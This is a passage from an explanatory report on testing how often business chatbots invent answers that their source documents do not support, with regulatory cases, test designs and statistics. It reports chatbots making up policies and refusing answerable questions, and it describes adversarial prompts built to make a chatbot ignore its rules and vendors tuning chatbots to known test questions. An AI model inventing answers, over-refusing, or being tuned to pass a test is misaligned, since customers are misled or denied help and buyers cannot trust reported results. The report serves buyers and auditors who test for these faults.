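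| Always makes up an answer | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The worst chatbot gets the highest score. A stricter definition might require the customer to confirm that the reply helped, but a customer who believes a wrong answer will also say it did.

Other popular figures have similar problems. Sethu reports that one company had an 83.9% "meaningful conversation rate", with sessions averaging 4.6 minutes, and that another automated 93% of its sales staff's queries. The post presents the first figure as evidence that the agent handles unexpected questions using approved knowledge. But a buyer may spend 4.6 minutes reading invented answers, and a query counts as automated whether the answer was right or wrong. High rates may mean that people find the product useful, but they don't show how often it is wrong.

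### Singapore's questionnaire for chatbot vendors

A buyer who uses a formal checklist can also miss the problem. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) pre-approves digital products for small and medium-sized businesses. *Chatbots for Customer Engagement*, the questionnaire IMDA used in May 2026, requires vendors to answer "yes" to every mandatory question to proceed.

One mandatory question is directly relevant to made-up answers. To meet it, the product must let the business owner restrict the chatbot's responses to information on the business's website and set rules for passing certain enquiries to staff. Both functions would help the gear shop.

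IMDA asks vendors to demonstrate each mandatory function with screenshots and write-ups. A screenshot can show that a setting exists, but not how the chatbot replies to a question the documents don't answer when the setting is on. Instructions to answer only from the documents almost eliminated unsupported claims in Mohammadi's test but not on PolicyBench, so the existence of such a setting is weak evidence that it works.

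Vendors can also submit a report from Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models. This is optional, but a vendor that has used the toolkit must supply results on three benchmarks. One covers hate and another, the Bias Benchmark for QA, covers social bias. The third, UCI Adult, is a set of census records that researchers use to predict people's incomes. Some questions in the bias benchmark leave out the information needed to answer them, but they are meant to reveal stereotypes and are unrelated to what a business's website omits.

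A vendor could therefore win approval without anyone testing what its chatbot does when the website lacks the answer. Automatic source citations are also optional, and the outside tests of commercial products found many wrong answers even with sources attached.

The rules on security are much stricter. The vendor must submit a report from a qualified third party that has tried to break into the product within the past 12 months. The report must cover the testers' methods, findings and evidence of fixes or plans for them. The vendor doesn't have to submit anything similar on the accuracy of answers, although GovTech, another Singapore agency, developed a tool for testing accuracy.

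IMDA requires vendors to brief each client on the risks, including inaccurate answers, and to obtain a written acknowledgement before the client gets the product. This should discourage clients from assuming that the chatbot is always right. But they would still not know whether to expect made-up answers to 4% or 40% of the questions that their documents don't answer.

A questionnaire for thousands of different businesses can't include a test on each one's documents, but it could ask every vendor to test its chatbot on the same set of sample documents with known gaps and submit the replies.

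### An advertised error rate of one in 100,000

Regulators have started to challenge companies whose accuracy claims appear to exceed their evidence. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to a 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General's office.

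The attorney general's investigators concluded that Pieces' figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The company denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The two sides settled, so no court decided what the true rate was.

It takes an enormous test to support such a claim. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe errors in n summaries would be:

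(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that its rate of severe errors was below 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Its checkers would also have to catch every severe error that occurred. A company can also lower its rate by counting fewer mistakes as severe.

The settlement included no fine, but it set conditions on how Pieces could advertise. According to National Law Review's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement* (2024), if Pieces advertises a measurement of its AI's output, it must either clearly disclose what the measurement means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.

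Pieces must also give customers documents that explain its products' known limitations, the kind of data or models the products use, and the misuses that make errors more likely. It must give them enough information to watch for patterns of inaccurate output. The terms last for five years, but the company can ask to end them after one. The state will monitor compliance periodically (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*).

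These terms would help a chatbot buyer. A vendor that advertised a 2% error rate under them would have to explain how it chose its questions, and the shop could then see that the documents answered every question. The settlement binds only Pieces, but any buyer can ask a vendor for the same information.

A later American case is an even closer parallel to the gap between 2% and 5.8%, although the product was not a chatbot. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC, the US agency that enforces the law on deceptive advertising, announced that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. The agency alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while marketing the tool to people with all kinds of text.

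Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the FTC's final order against Workado to 28 August 2025. According to the FTC, Workado can't make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence. Workado would break the order if it made a claim first and tested it later, even if the claim turned out to be true.

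The FTC has also acted against Air AI, a company that sold conversational AI for customer service. In August 2025, the agency accused it of deceptive marketing, including the claim that its product could replace human representatives. The case provides little evidence about made-up answers because the complaint was mostly about how much money buyers could expect to make. MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026) reports a ban on marketing business opportunities and an $18 million judgment, most of it suspended because the defendants could not pay.

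### The Air Canada chatbot

When a chatbot gives a customer wrong information, the operator may have to compensate the customer. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights, and Air Canada then refused a refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

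Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

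The tribunal's decision in the Air Canada case doesn't support the common claim that an AI invented a policy. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so readers of the decision can't tell whether the chatbot used a language model. The conversation took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may have written a faulty scripted reply. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* nevertheless attributes the error to a system that failed to recognise that it didn't know the answer.

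The chatbot's reply linked to a page on the airline's website which correctly stated that the policy did not apply after travel. If the chatbot used the website as its knowledge base, its sources contained the right answer, and an ordinary accuracy test could have caught the mistake. The case is good evidence that an operator can be liable for its chatbot's mistakes, but not that missing documents caused this one.

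Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A gear shop that put a link under its made-up tent rule might get the same response, although a small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

In April 2025, according to PYMNTS, the support chatbot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. Co-founder Michael Truell replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy, but the story had already spread. PYMNTS does not describe the chatbot's documents or how it searched them, so the cause of the answer is unclear. Still, a demonstration using questions about Cursor's real policies could not have revealed that the chatbot would invent one.

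### A German ruling on checking answers against sources

In May 2026, the regional court in Munich dealt more directly with text that goes beyond its sources. In LG München I (2026), it granted two publishing companies an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google writes from web pages and shows with its search results. People who searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, saw an overview that began with "yes" and described dishonest business practices.

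The overview connected the publishers with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first source listed did not mention the publishers. The summary attached information about one subject to another, a mistake similar to applying a sleeping-bag rule to a tent.

Google argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI-written text blindly. The court answered that whoever makes a statement is usually still liable for it, even if readers can check it elsewhere. The overview made sense by itself and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The court also reasoned that the feature would lose much of its value if readers had to check every link.

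The court also found that Google could have checked the overview, at least by comparing it with the pages it drew on, but had not done so even after the publishers complained. This comparison is essentially a support check, although the judges did not consider how often such checks go wrong.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual, because the court held Google directly liable. Search engines previously had more protection for results that only pointed to other people's pages. This is an early ruling from a lower court, and AI Overviews draw on the open web, so another court might treat a shop's chatbot differently. TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026) reports that Google planned to challenge the judgment, describing the errors as isolated and most summaries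 as accurate. That may be true, but the accuracy of other summaries does little to help a company falsely accused of fraud.

In April 2026, the Italian Competition Authority closed investigations into DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI after the companies promised clearer information about the risk of hallucinations, including before people buy or register. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the regulator neither fined the companies nor formally found that they had broken the law. Such a warning may make customers more careful, but two chatbots can carry the same warning even if one makes up return periods ten times as often as the other.

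## How buyers and auditors can run the test

A buyer who wants to know how often a chatbot makes up answers has to test it on the documents it will use. Several organisations have run similar tests and described their methods, but most have not published their results.

### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired 17 organisations that were using language models in real products with 16 outside testing firms. According to the foundation's report on the pilot, 13 of the 17 products looked up documents before answering.

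Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many pairs spent a total of 50 to 100 hours. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or writing suitable test questions. IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results, so the pilot is more useful for learning how to run a test than for estimating how often chatbots fail.

The test of Changi Airport's chatbot covered both made-up answers and needless refusals. The testing firm Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and generated large numbers of questions that each might ask. The test measured needless refusals as the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered, given its role and its documents. This share depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a chatbot declines 10 of 100 answerable questions and every unanswerable one. Half of its refusals are needless if the test has 10 unanswerable questions, but only 9%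 are if it has 100. Dividing needless refusals by the number of answerable questions is safer, because it gives 10% in both cases.

### The road-safety chatbot

The pilot case closest to the gear shop's problem is a multinational insurer's website chatbot, which gives road-safety advice from a public document of about 200 pages. The AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* describes how Verify AI, a firm that measures the risks of AI products, tested the chatbot.

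The Verify AI testers could see only the chatbot's replies. They did not know which language model it used, what extra safeguards the insurer had added or which passages the search retrieved. The chatbot accepted at most 300 characters at a time and stopped answering after ten questions in a row. The testers wrote scripts to manage the conversations.

The testers began with questions that the document answers. They cut the document into chunks of various sizes and had a language model write questions from the chunks. An LLM judge decided whether each reply matched the meaning of the text, and simple text-matching software checked the citation. The testers also counted refusals and found the rate "concerning". Many of the replies that had lowered the accuracy score were refusals, not wrong answers.

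The next questions were about traffic law and safe driving topics that the document might cover only partly or not at all. The testers took these from other documents and from language models' general knowledge, and wrote some by hand. This part of the test is most like asking the gear shop's chatbot about a tent.

The last set contained adversarial prompts, designed to make the chatbot ignore its rules or produce harmful content. Verify AI trained other models to imitate the chatbot, then used them to find prompts that were likely to work.

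The testers used 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 that went beyond the document and 50,000 adversarial prompts. The test was less broad than these numbers suggest. Ten thousand questions from 200 pages is 50 a page, so many must have been about the same facts.

Verify AI found that hallucinations were "frequent" but hard to verify without seeing the retrieved passages, and that the chatbot often refused reasonable safety questions. The case study gives no rates for either problem.

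Verify AI counted a statement as a hallucination only if no evidence supported it, in the retrieved text or anywhere else. It also counted refusing a legitimate road-safety question as a fault. A true answer drawn from the model's training instead of the documents would therefore pass, and an abstention could fail. A tester using canary questions would fail the first reply and pass the second. Verify AI's definitions suit a chatbot that covers public road rules better than one that covers a shop's private returns policy.

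The work took about 38 hours of Verify AI's time and 8 hours of the insurer's. Using language models cost less than £1,000, although Verify AI also used its own software and computers.

### Guidance, indexes and government pilots

IMDA drew on the pilot when writing its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines. Version 1.0 came out in January 2026, and Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that a kit for AI agents extended it in October.

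To check for made-up answers, IMDA recommends testing whether a chatbot is accurate within its subject and refuses questions outside it. Its example of an outside question is asking a shop's chatbot whether parents should be responsible for their children's crimes. A chatbot could refuse that question and still invent a return period for tents. IMDA's kit covers missing facts within the chatbot's subject mainly through a case study of KnowOrNot, the tool that hides one fact at a time. A tester who skips that case study could follow most of the guidance and still miss invented answers of this kind.

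IMDA's advice on thresholds is more useful. It recommends setting the pass mark before the test, to avoid "moving goalposts", and documenting the reasons for any later change. It doesn't set a single pass mark for all apps, because a mistake by a medical chatbot does more harm than one by a poetry app.

Resaro, a testing firm that took part in the pilot, also tested a Singapore Airlines assistant that answers travellers' questions from the airline's documents. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes 2,800 questions. Software wrote about two-thirds of them, and the rest were the airline's own test questions, altered with misspellings, synonyms and the like. The questions came with reference answers, so the test measured errors only where the documents held an answer.

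Resaro has since developed the AI Solutions Quality Index, which rates a product at one of five levels on each of several measures that vary by product type. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* reports that Resaro has applied the index in public administration and legal services. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* (2026) includes a case on a chatbot that gives citizens official statistics.

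With separate levels, a buyer could see that a chatbot rarely makes things up but refuses too often, which a single pass or fail would hide. But a small test may not be enough to determine which level a chatbot belongs in. Suppose the boundaries for made-up answers were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%. A chatbot that made up no answers in 50 questions could plausibly belong in any of the top four levels, since its true rate could be as high as 5.8%.

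New Zealand's government tested a search assistant that covered 21 of its websites. It used 104 questions from 15 agencies in four rounds of automated testing, and had 26 people try the assistant in interviews and another 95 try it remotely. The government recommends taking test questions from websites, emails and call centres, and having agency experts describe the ideal answers.

The team required the assistant to be able to say "I don't know" and direct people to the right service. But the automated tests scored completeness, tone, plain language and whether the assistant understood the question. None of these directly counts made-up answers, and the published account gives no scores. The 90% accuracy that the British government reported for GOV.UK Chat also doesn't show made-up answers separately.

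### Choosing the questions

The gear shop can borrow from all of these tests. It should first save a dated copy of the documents the chatbot will use. Otherwise, if someone later adds a tent rule to the returns policy, nobody will be able to prove that the chatbot invented its answer.

The questions should come from customers where possible. A shop with no chatbot yet can collect them from emails, searches on its website and what staff at the till remember being asked. It should keep the customers' spelling and explanations, since the Minecraft study found more made-up answers when questions opened with a scene. It should remove personal details, because people enter a lot of them. The New Zealand team found passport and case numbers in comments sent to a government website.

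Someone then takes a random sample of these questions and marks which ones the documents answer. If 24 out of 200 have no answer in the documents, about 12% of customers' questions are undocumented, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 17%. The shop needs this percentage to work out its overall error rate, and a vendor can't supply it. At that rate, the shop would have to read about 500 questions to collect 60 undocumented ones.

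The tester should also write some near-miss questions. For each rule in the documents, they can ask about a similar product that the rule doesn't mention. For the sleeping-bag rule, they could ask about tents, sleeping mats and hammocks. These questions are harder than average, so the shop should report their results separately and use only the random sample to estimate how often customers will get made-up answers.

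A second person then checks that the documents don't answer the undocumented questions. This person should get the documented and undocumented questions in one shuffled list, without labels, and search for an answer to each, trying synonyms and reading the most likely pages in full. If they fail to find the answer to 3 of 60 documented questions, they miss about 5% of answers, so a few of the supposedly undocumented questions may have answers too. The shop should drop any question on which the two people still disagree.

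The documented questions measure over-refusal. They should come from the same customers' messages as the undocumented ones, so that the two groups don't differ in style, and the groups should be about the same size. Close pairs help, such as a question about returning a sleeping bag and the same question about a tent.

### Asking the questions and grading the replies

The tester should ask the questions in the website's chat window, as customers would. Testing the language model alone would miss the effects of the search, the instruction and any filters. A private copy of the site is fine if it has the same settings.

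Earlier questions can make a chatbot more or less likely to abstain, so the tester should start a new conversation for each question unless it only makes sense as a follow-up. The tester should ask each question at least three times, preferably on different days, and save every reply with the date and any sources the chatbot cites.

Grading works best in two steps. In the first, a grader labels each reply as an answer, an abstention, a premise denial or a mixture, without knowing which product generated it or whether the documents contain the answer. Otherwise, a grader who knew the chatbot should have declined might read a vague reply more generously. In the second step, someone compares the answers with the documents.

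LLM judges can do much of the first step, since they detect plain abstentions well. A person should read all the mixed replies and a random sample of the others. The shop should decide beforehand how to count hedged replies.

Here is how the shop might report an invented result, with 60 questions of each kind and three tries at each:

| | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented: made-up answer every time | 5 of 60 | 8% |
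| Undocumented: made-up answer on one of three tries | 3 of 60 | 5% |
| Documented: declined every time | 4 of 60 | 7% |
| Documented: wrong answer every time | 1 of 60 | 2% |

Eight of the 60 undocumented questions (13%) produced at least one made-up answer, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 24%. Of the 180 replies, 18 (10%) were made up. The rate per reply is closer to what the average customer would experience on such questions, while the rate per question shows how many subjects the chatbot can't handle reliably. Both are worth reporting, alongside the over-refusals.

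### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the chatbot handles all 50 undocumented questions properly. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero, because a chatbot that fails occasionally will sometimes get through 50 questions by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% one-sided confidence:

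p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 questions this is 5.8%, and for 300 it is 1.0%.

| Independent questions | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If the chatbot fails none of them, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 9.5% with 30 prompts, 5.8% with 50, 3.0% with 100 and 1.5% with 200. Such a result may be enough for a gear shop, but it is weak evidence for a service that handles visa deadlines.

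Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the pilot's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrongly puts the number at about 10,000, and IMDA repeats that figure in its kit. Running 10,000 prompts gives only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

Asking the same question again doesn't add a new question to the total. If the shop asks 50 questions six times each, it has 300 replies, but it can't claim the 1.0% limit. The replies to one question tend to agree with each other. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

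effective size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of tries at each, and r is the correlation between replies to the same question. If r is 0.8, the 300 replies give about as much information as 60 independent ones. If the chatbot always behaves the same way on a given question, r is 1 and the 300 replies give only as much information as 50 independent ones.

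Questions can also repeat each other without using the same words. "Can I bring back a tent?" and "How long do I have to return a tent?" test the same gap, so the shop should count them as one question.

The limits apply only to questions like those in the sample. A perfect score on questions about returns doesn't show that the chatbot will admit it has no information about waterproof ratings.

### Testing again after a change

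A test result describes the chatbot as it was on the day of the test. IMDA recommends testing again after a change to the language model, the instruction or the design of the system, and at regular intervals even without such changes. The experiments on Minecraft questions support retesting after a change, because switching on step-by-step reasoning or adding more rounds of search changed how often the same model abstained.

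Changes to the documents also affect the test. If the shop adds a tent rule, the documents now answer the tent question, so it should move to the other group. A new page can also create a near-miss. If the shop publishes a 21-day rule for sleeping mats, the chatbot has another period it could wrongly give for a hammock.

Repeating the same questions makes it easier to detect a change. Suppose that after an update, eight of the 60 undocumented questions go from pass to fail and one goes from fail to pass. If the update had made no difference, each of the nine would have been equally likely to move either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The update therefore probably made the chatbot worse.

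### Putting the result in a contract

The Open Contracting Partnership, an organisation that advises governments on procurement, recommends a paid trial before full deployment. Its *Best practices in AI procurement* also advises buyers to write evaluation criteria before they read any proposals, tie payments to tested functions, and set service targets with penalties. It suggests including the right to end a contract with 60 to 90 days' notice.

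It also tells buyers to pay for measurable outcomes, but the resolution rate would be a poor choice, since made-up answers can raise it.

A contract term that only forbids hallucinations is hard to enforce because the two sides may disagree about what counts as one. A city council could instead write a term like this: "The chatbot may give unsupported answers to no more than 4 of 200 questions that the documents of 1 March do not answer, and may decline no more than 10 of 200 questions that they do answer." The contract should state that premise denials count as unsupported answers, how many tries each question gets, whether one bad reply fails the question, and who grades the replies. It also needs a procedure for disputes, such as having a third person read the reply and the documents.

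Allowing four failures may seem lax, but a rule of no failures can reject good products unless the test is very small, and then it proves little. These are the chances of passing two possible rules:

| Rule | Chatbot with a true rate of 5% | Chatbot with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 60 questions | 4.6% | 55% |
| No more than four failures in 200 questions | 2.6% | 95% |

Both rules usually reject the chatbot that fails 5% of the time. The smaller test also rejects the much better chatbot almost half the time, which a vendor could reasonably object to.

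The contract should require the vendor to tell the buyer before changing the model, the instruction or the search, and to allow time to test the new version. Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* includes questions about version control for prompts and model settings, and about who will test the product. It is best to settle these points before signing, because the vendor may later treat a retest as an extra.

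A small shop usually has to accept a vendor's standard terms, but it can run the test during a free trial or the first month of a monthly plan and cancel if the result is poor.

### What an auditor needs

An outside auditor can count made-up answers with only a way to ask questions, a complete copy of the documents and assurance that nobody will change the system during the test. Verify AI needed little more than this, partly because the insurer's source document was public. An auditor who can't see all the documents can't tell whether an answer is missing from them.

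More access to the system helps an auditor explain its failures. With the retrieved passages, the auditor can tell whether the search missed a rule or the model ignored it. With the model's instruction and version, the auditor knows what to hold constant in a retest. Verify AI found that most existing tools for testing such chatbots assume access to the retrieved text, and it had to build its own.

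Operators may resist giving this access, since instructions and search settings can be trade secrets. Confidentiality, privacy or security rules caused difficulties in five of the pilot's 17 cases. A confidentiality agreement can protect the instructions while allowing the auditor to publish the failure rates. The right to publish needs to be in writing before the test, because a vendor with a poor result has an incentive to keep it private.

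*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues for outside assessors to prevent conflicts of interest. Buyers in Singapore can now look for an accredited one. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year. It covers only specific kinds of testing, so a buyer should ask whether a firm has tested chatbots on questions the chatbots' documents don't answer.

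Two competent auditors could still report different rates for the same chatbot if they chose different questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot called for standards that would give "same system, two testers = same outcome". Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that aims to make tests easier to repeat and compare. Until there is an agreed method, auditors should publish how they chose their questions, and should publish the questions once they no longer need them.

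### Is it worth the cost?

Small organisations may object that all this is too much work. The gear shop's full test might take about 30 hours:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Sort 500 customers' questions, at 1 minute each | 8 hours |
| Check 120 questions against the documents, at 5 minutes each | 10 hours |
| Ask 120 questions three times, at 1 minute each | 6 hours |
| Grade 360 replies, at 1 minute each | 6 hours |

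At £20 an hour, that comes to £600. If the shop gets 1,000 questions a month and the chatbot makes up answers to 4% of them, at a cost of £12 each, the shop loses £480 a month. The test would pay for itself in less than two months if it led the shop to fix the problem or choose a better product. Software such as KnowOrNot can reduce the work by writing the questions, although they will sound less like those real customers ask.

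For a shop with only 50 questions a month, the same error rate costs £24, and the full test wouldn't save the shop enough to be worthwhile. The shop can still ask ten near-miss questions in an afternoon. A chatbot that makes up answers to 40% of such questions has only a 0.6% chance of passing all ten. Even if a chatbot does pass all ten, it could plausibly still make up answers to as many as 26% of such questions.

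### Keeping the questions from the vendor

A vendor that knows the test questions can prepare for them. It might add a line about tents to the chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot would then pass the test without getting better at handling other questions its sources don't answer. This needn't be dishonest, because fixing reported faults is part of a vendor's job.

The buyer can give the vendor one set of questions for improving the product and keep another secret for the acceptance test. The second set stays secret for only one test, because the vendor usually runs the chatbot and can read every question as soon as the buyer asks it. If the chatbot fails and the vendor asks for another try, the buyer needs new questions.

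Asking some old questions alongside the new ones shows whether the vendor has tuned the chatbot to the old ones. If the chatbot handles 48 of 50 old questions properly but only 35 of 50 new ones from the same source, its improvement is mostly limited to questions the vendor had seen. The buyer should use the results on the new questions to decide whether to accept the product.

### How low the rate has to be

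The acceptable failure rate varies by chatbot and by question. The shop might accept made-up answers to 5% of undocumented questions about camping, but not that rate for questions about whether a stove is safe to use inside a tent. IMDA suggests non-negotiable limits, which it calls "hard gates", where the harm could be severe or irreversible.

Its example of an ordinary pass mark comes from Litmus, a Singapore government service that tests chatbots with prompts meant to provoke unsafe or inappropriate replies. By default, Litmus requires 95% of replies to be safe, but a single harmful failure on a high-stakes subject calls for investigation whatever the overall score. The same rule would work for missing documents, so the shop could allow a few failures overall and still investigate any made-up answer about stoves.

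Hard gates need more questions than buyers may expect. If the shop asks 30 questions about safety and the chatbot passes them all, the true failure rate could still be 9.5%. Even at a rate of 1%, a visa service that each month receives 10,000 questions its documents don't answer would give made-up answers to 100 people. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent questions without a failure, more than most buyers could write and check.

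If a buyer can't afford a test that large, the operator can send questions on that subject to staff instead of letting the chatbot answer them. The test then only has to show that the chatbot recognises those questions, including badly worded ones.
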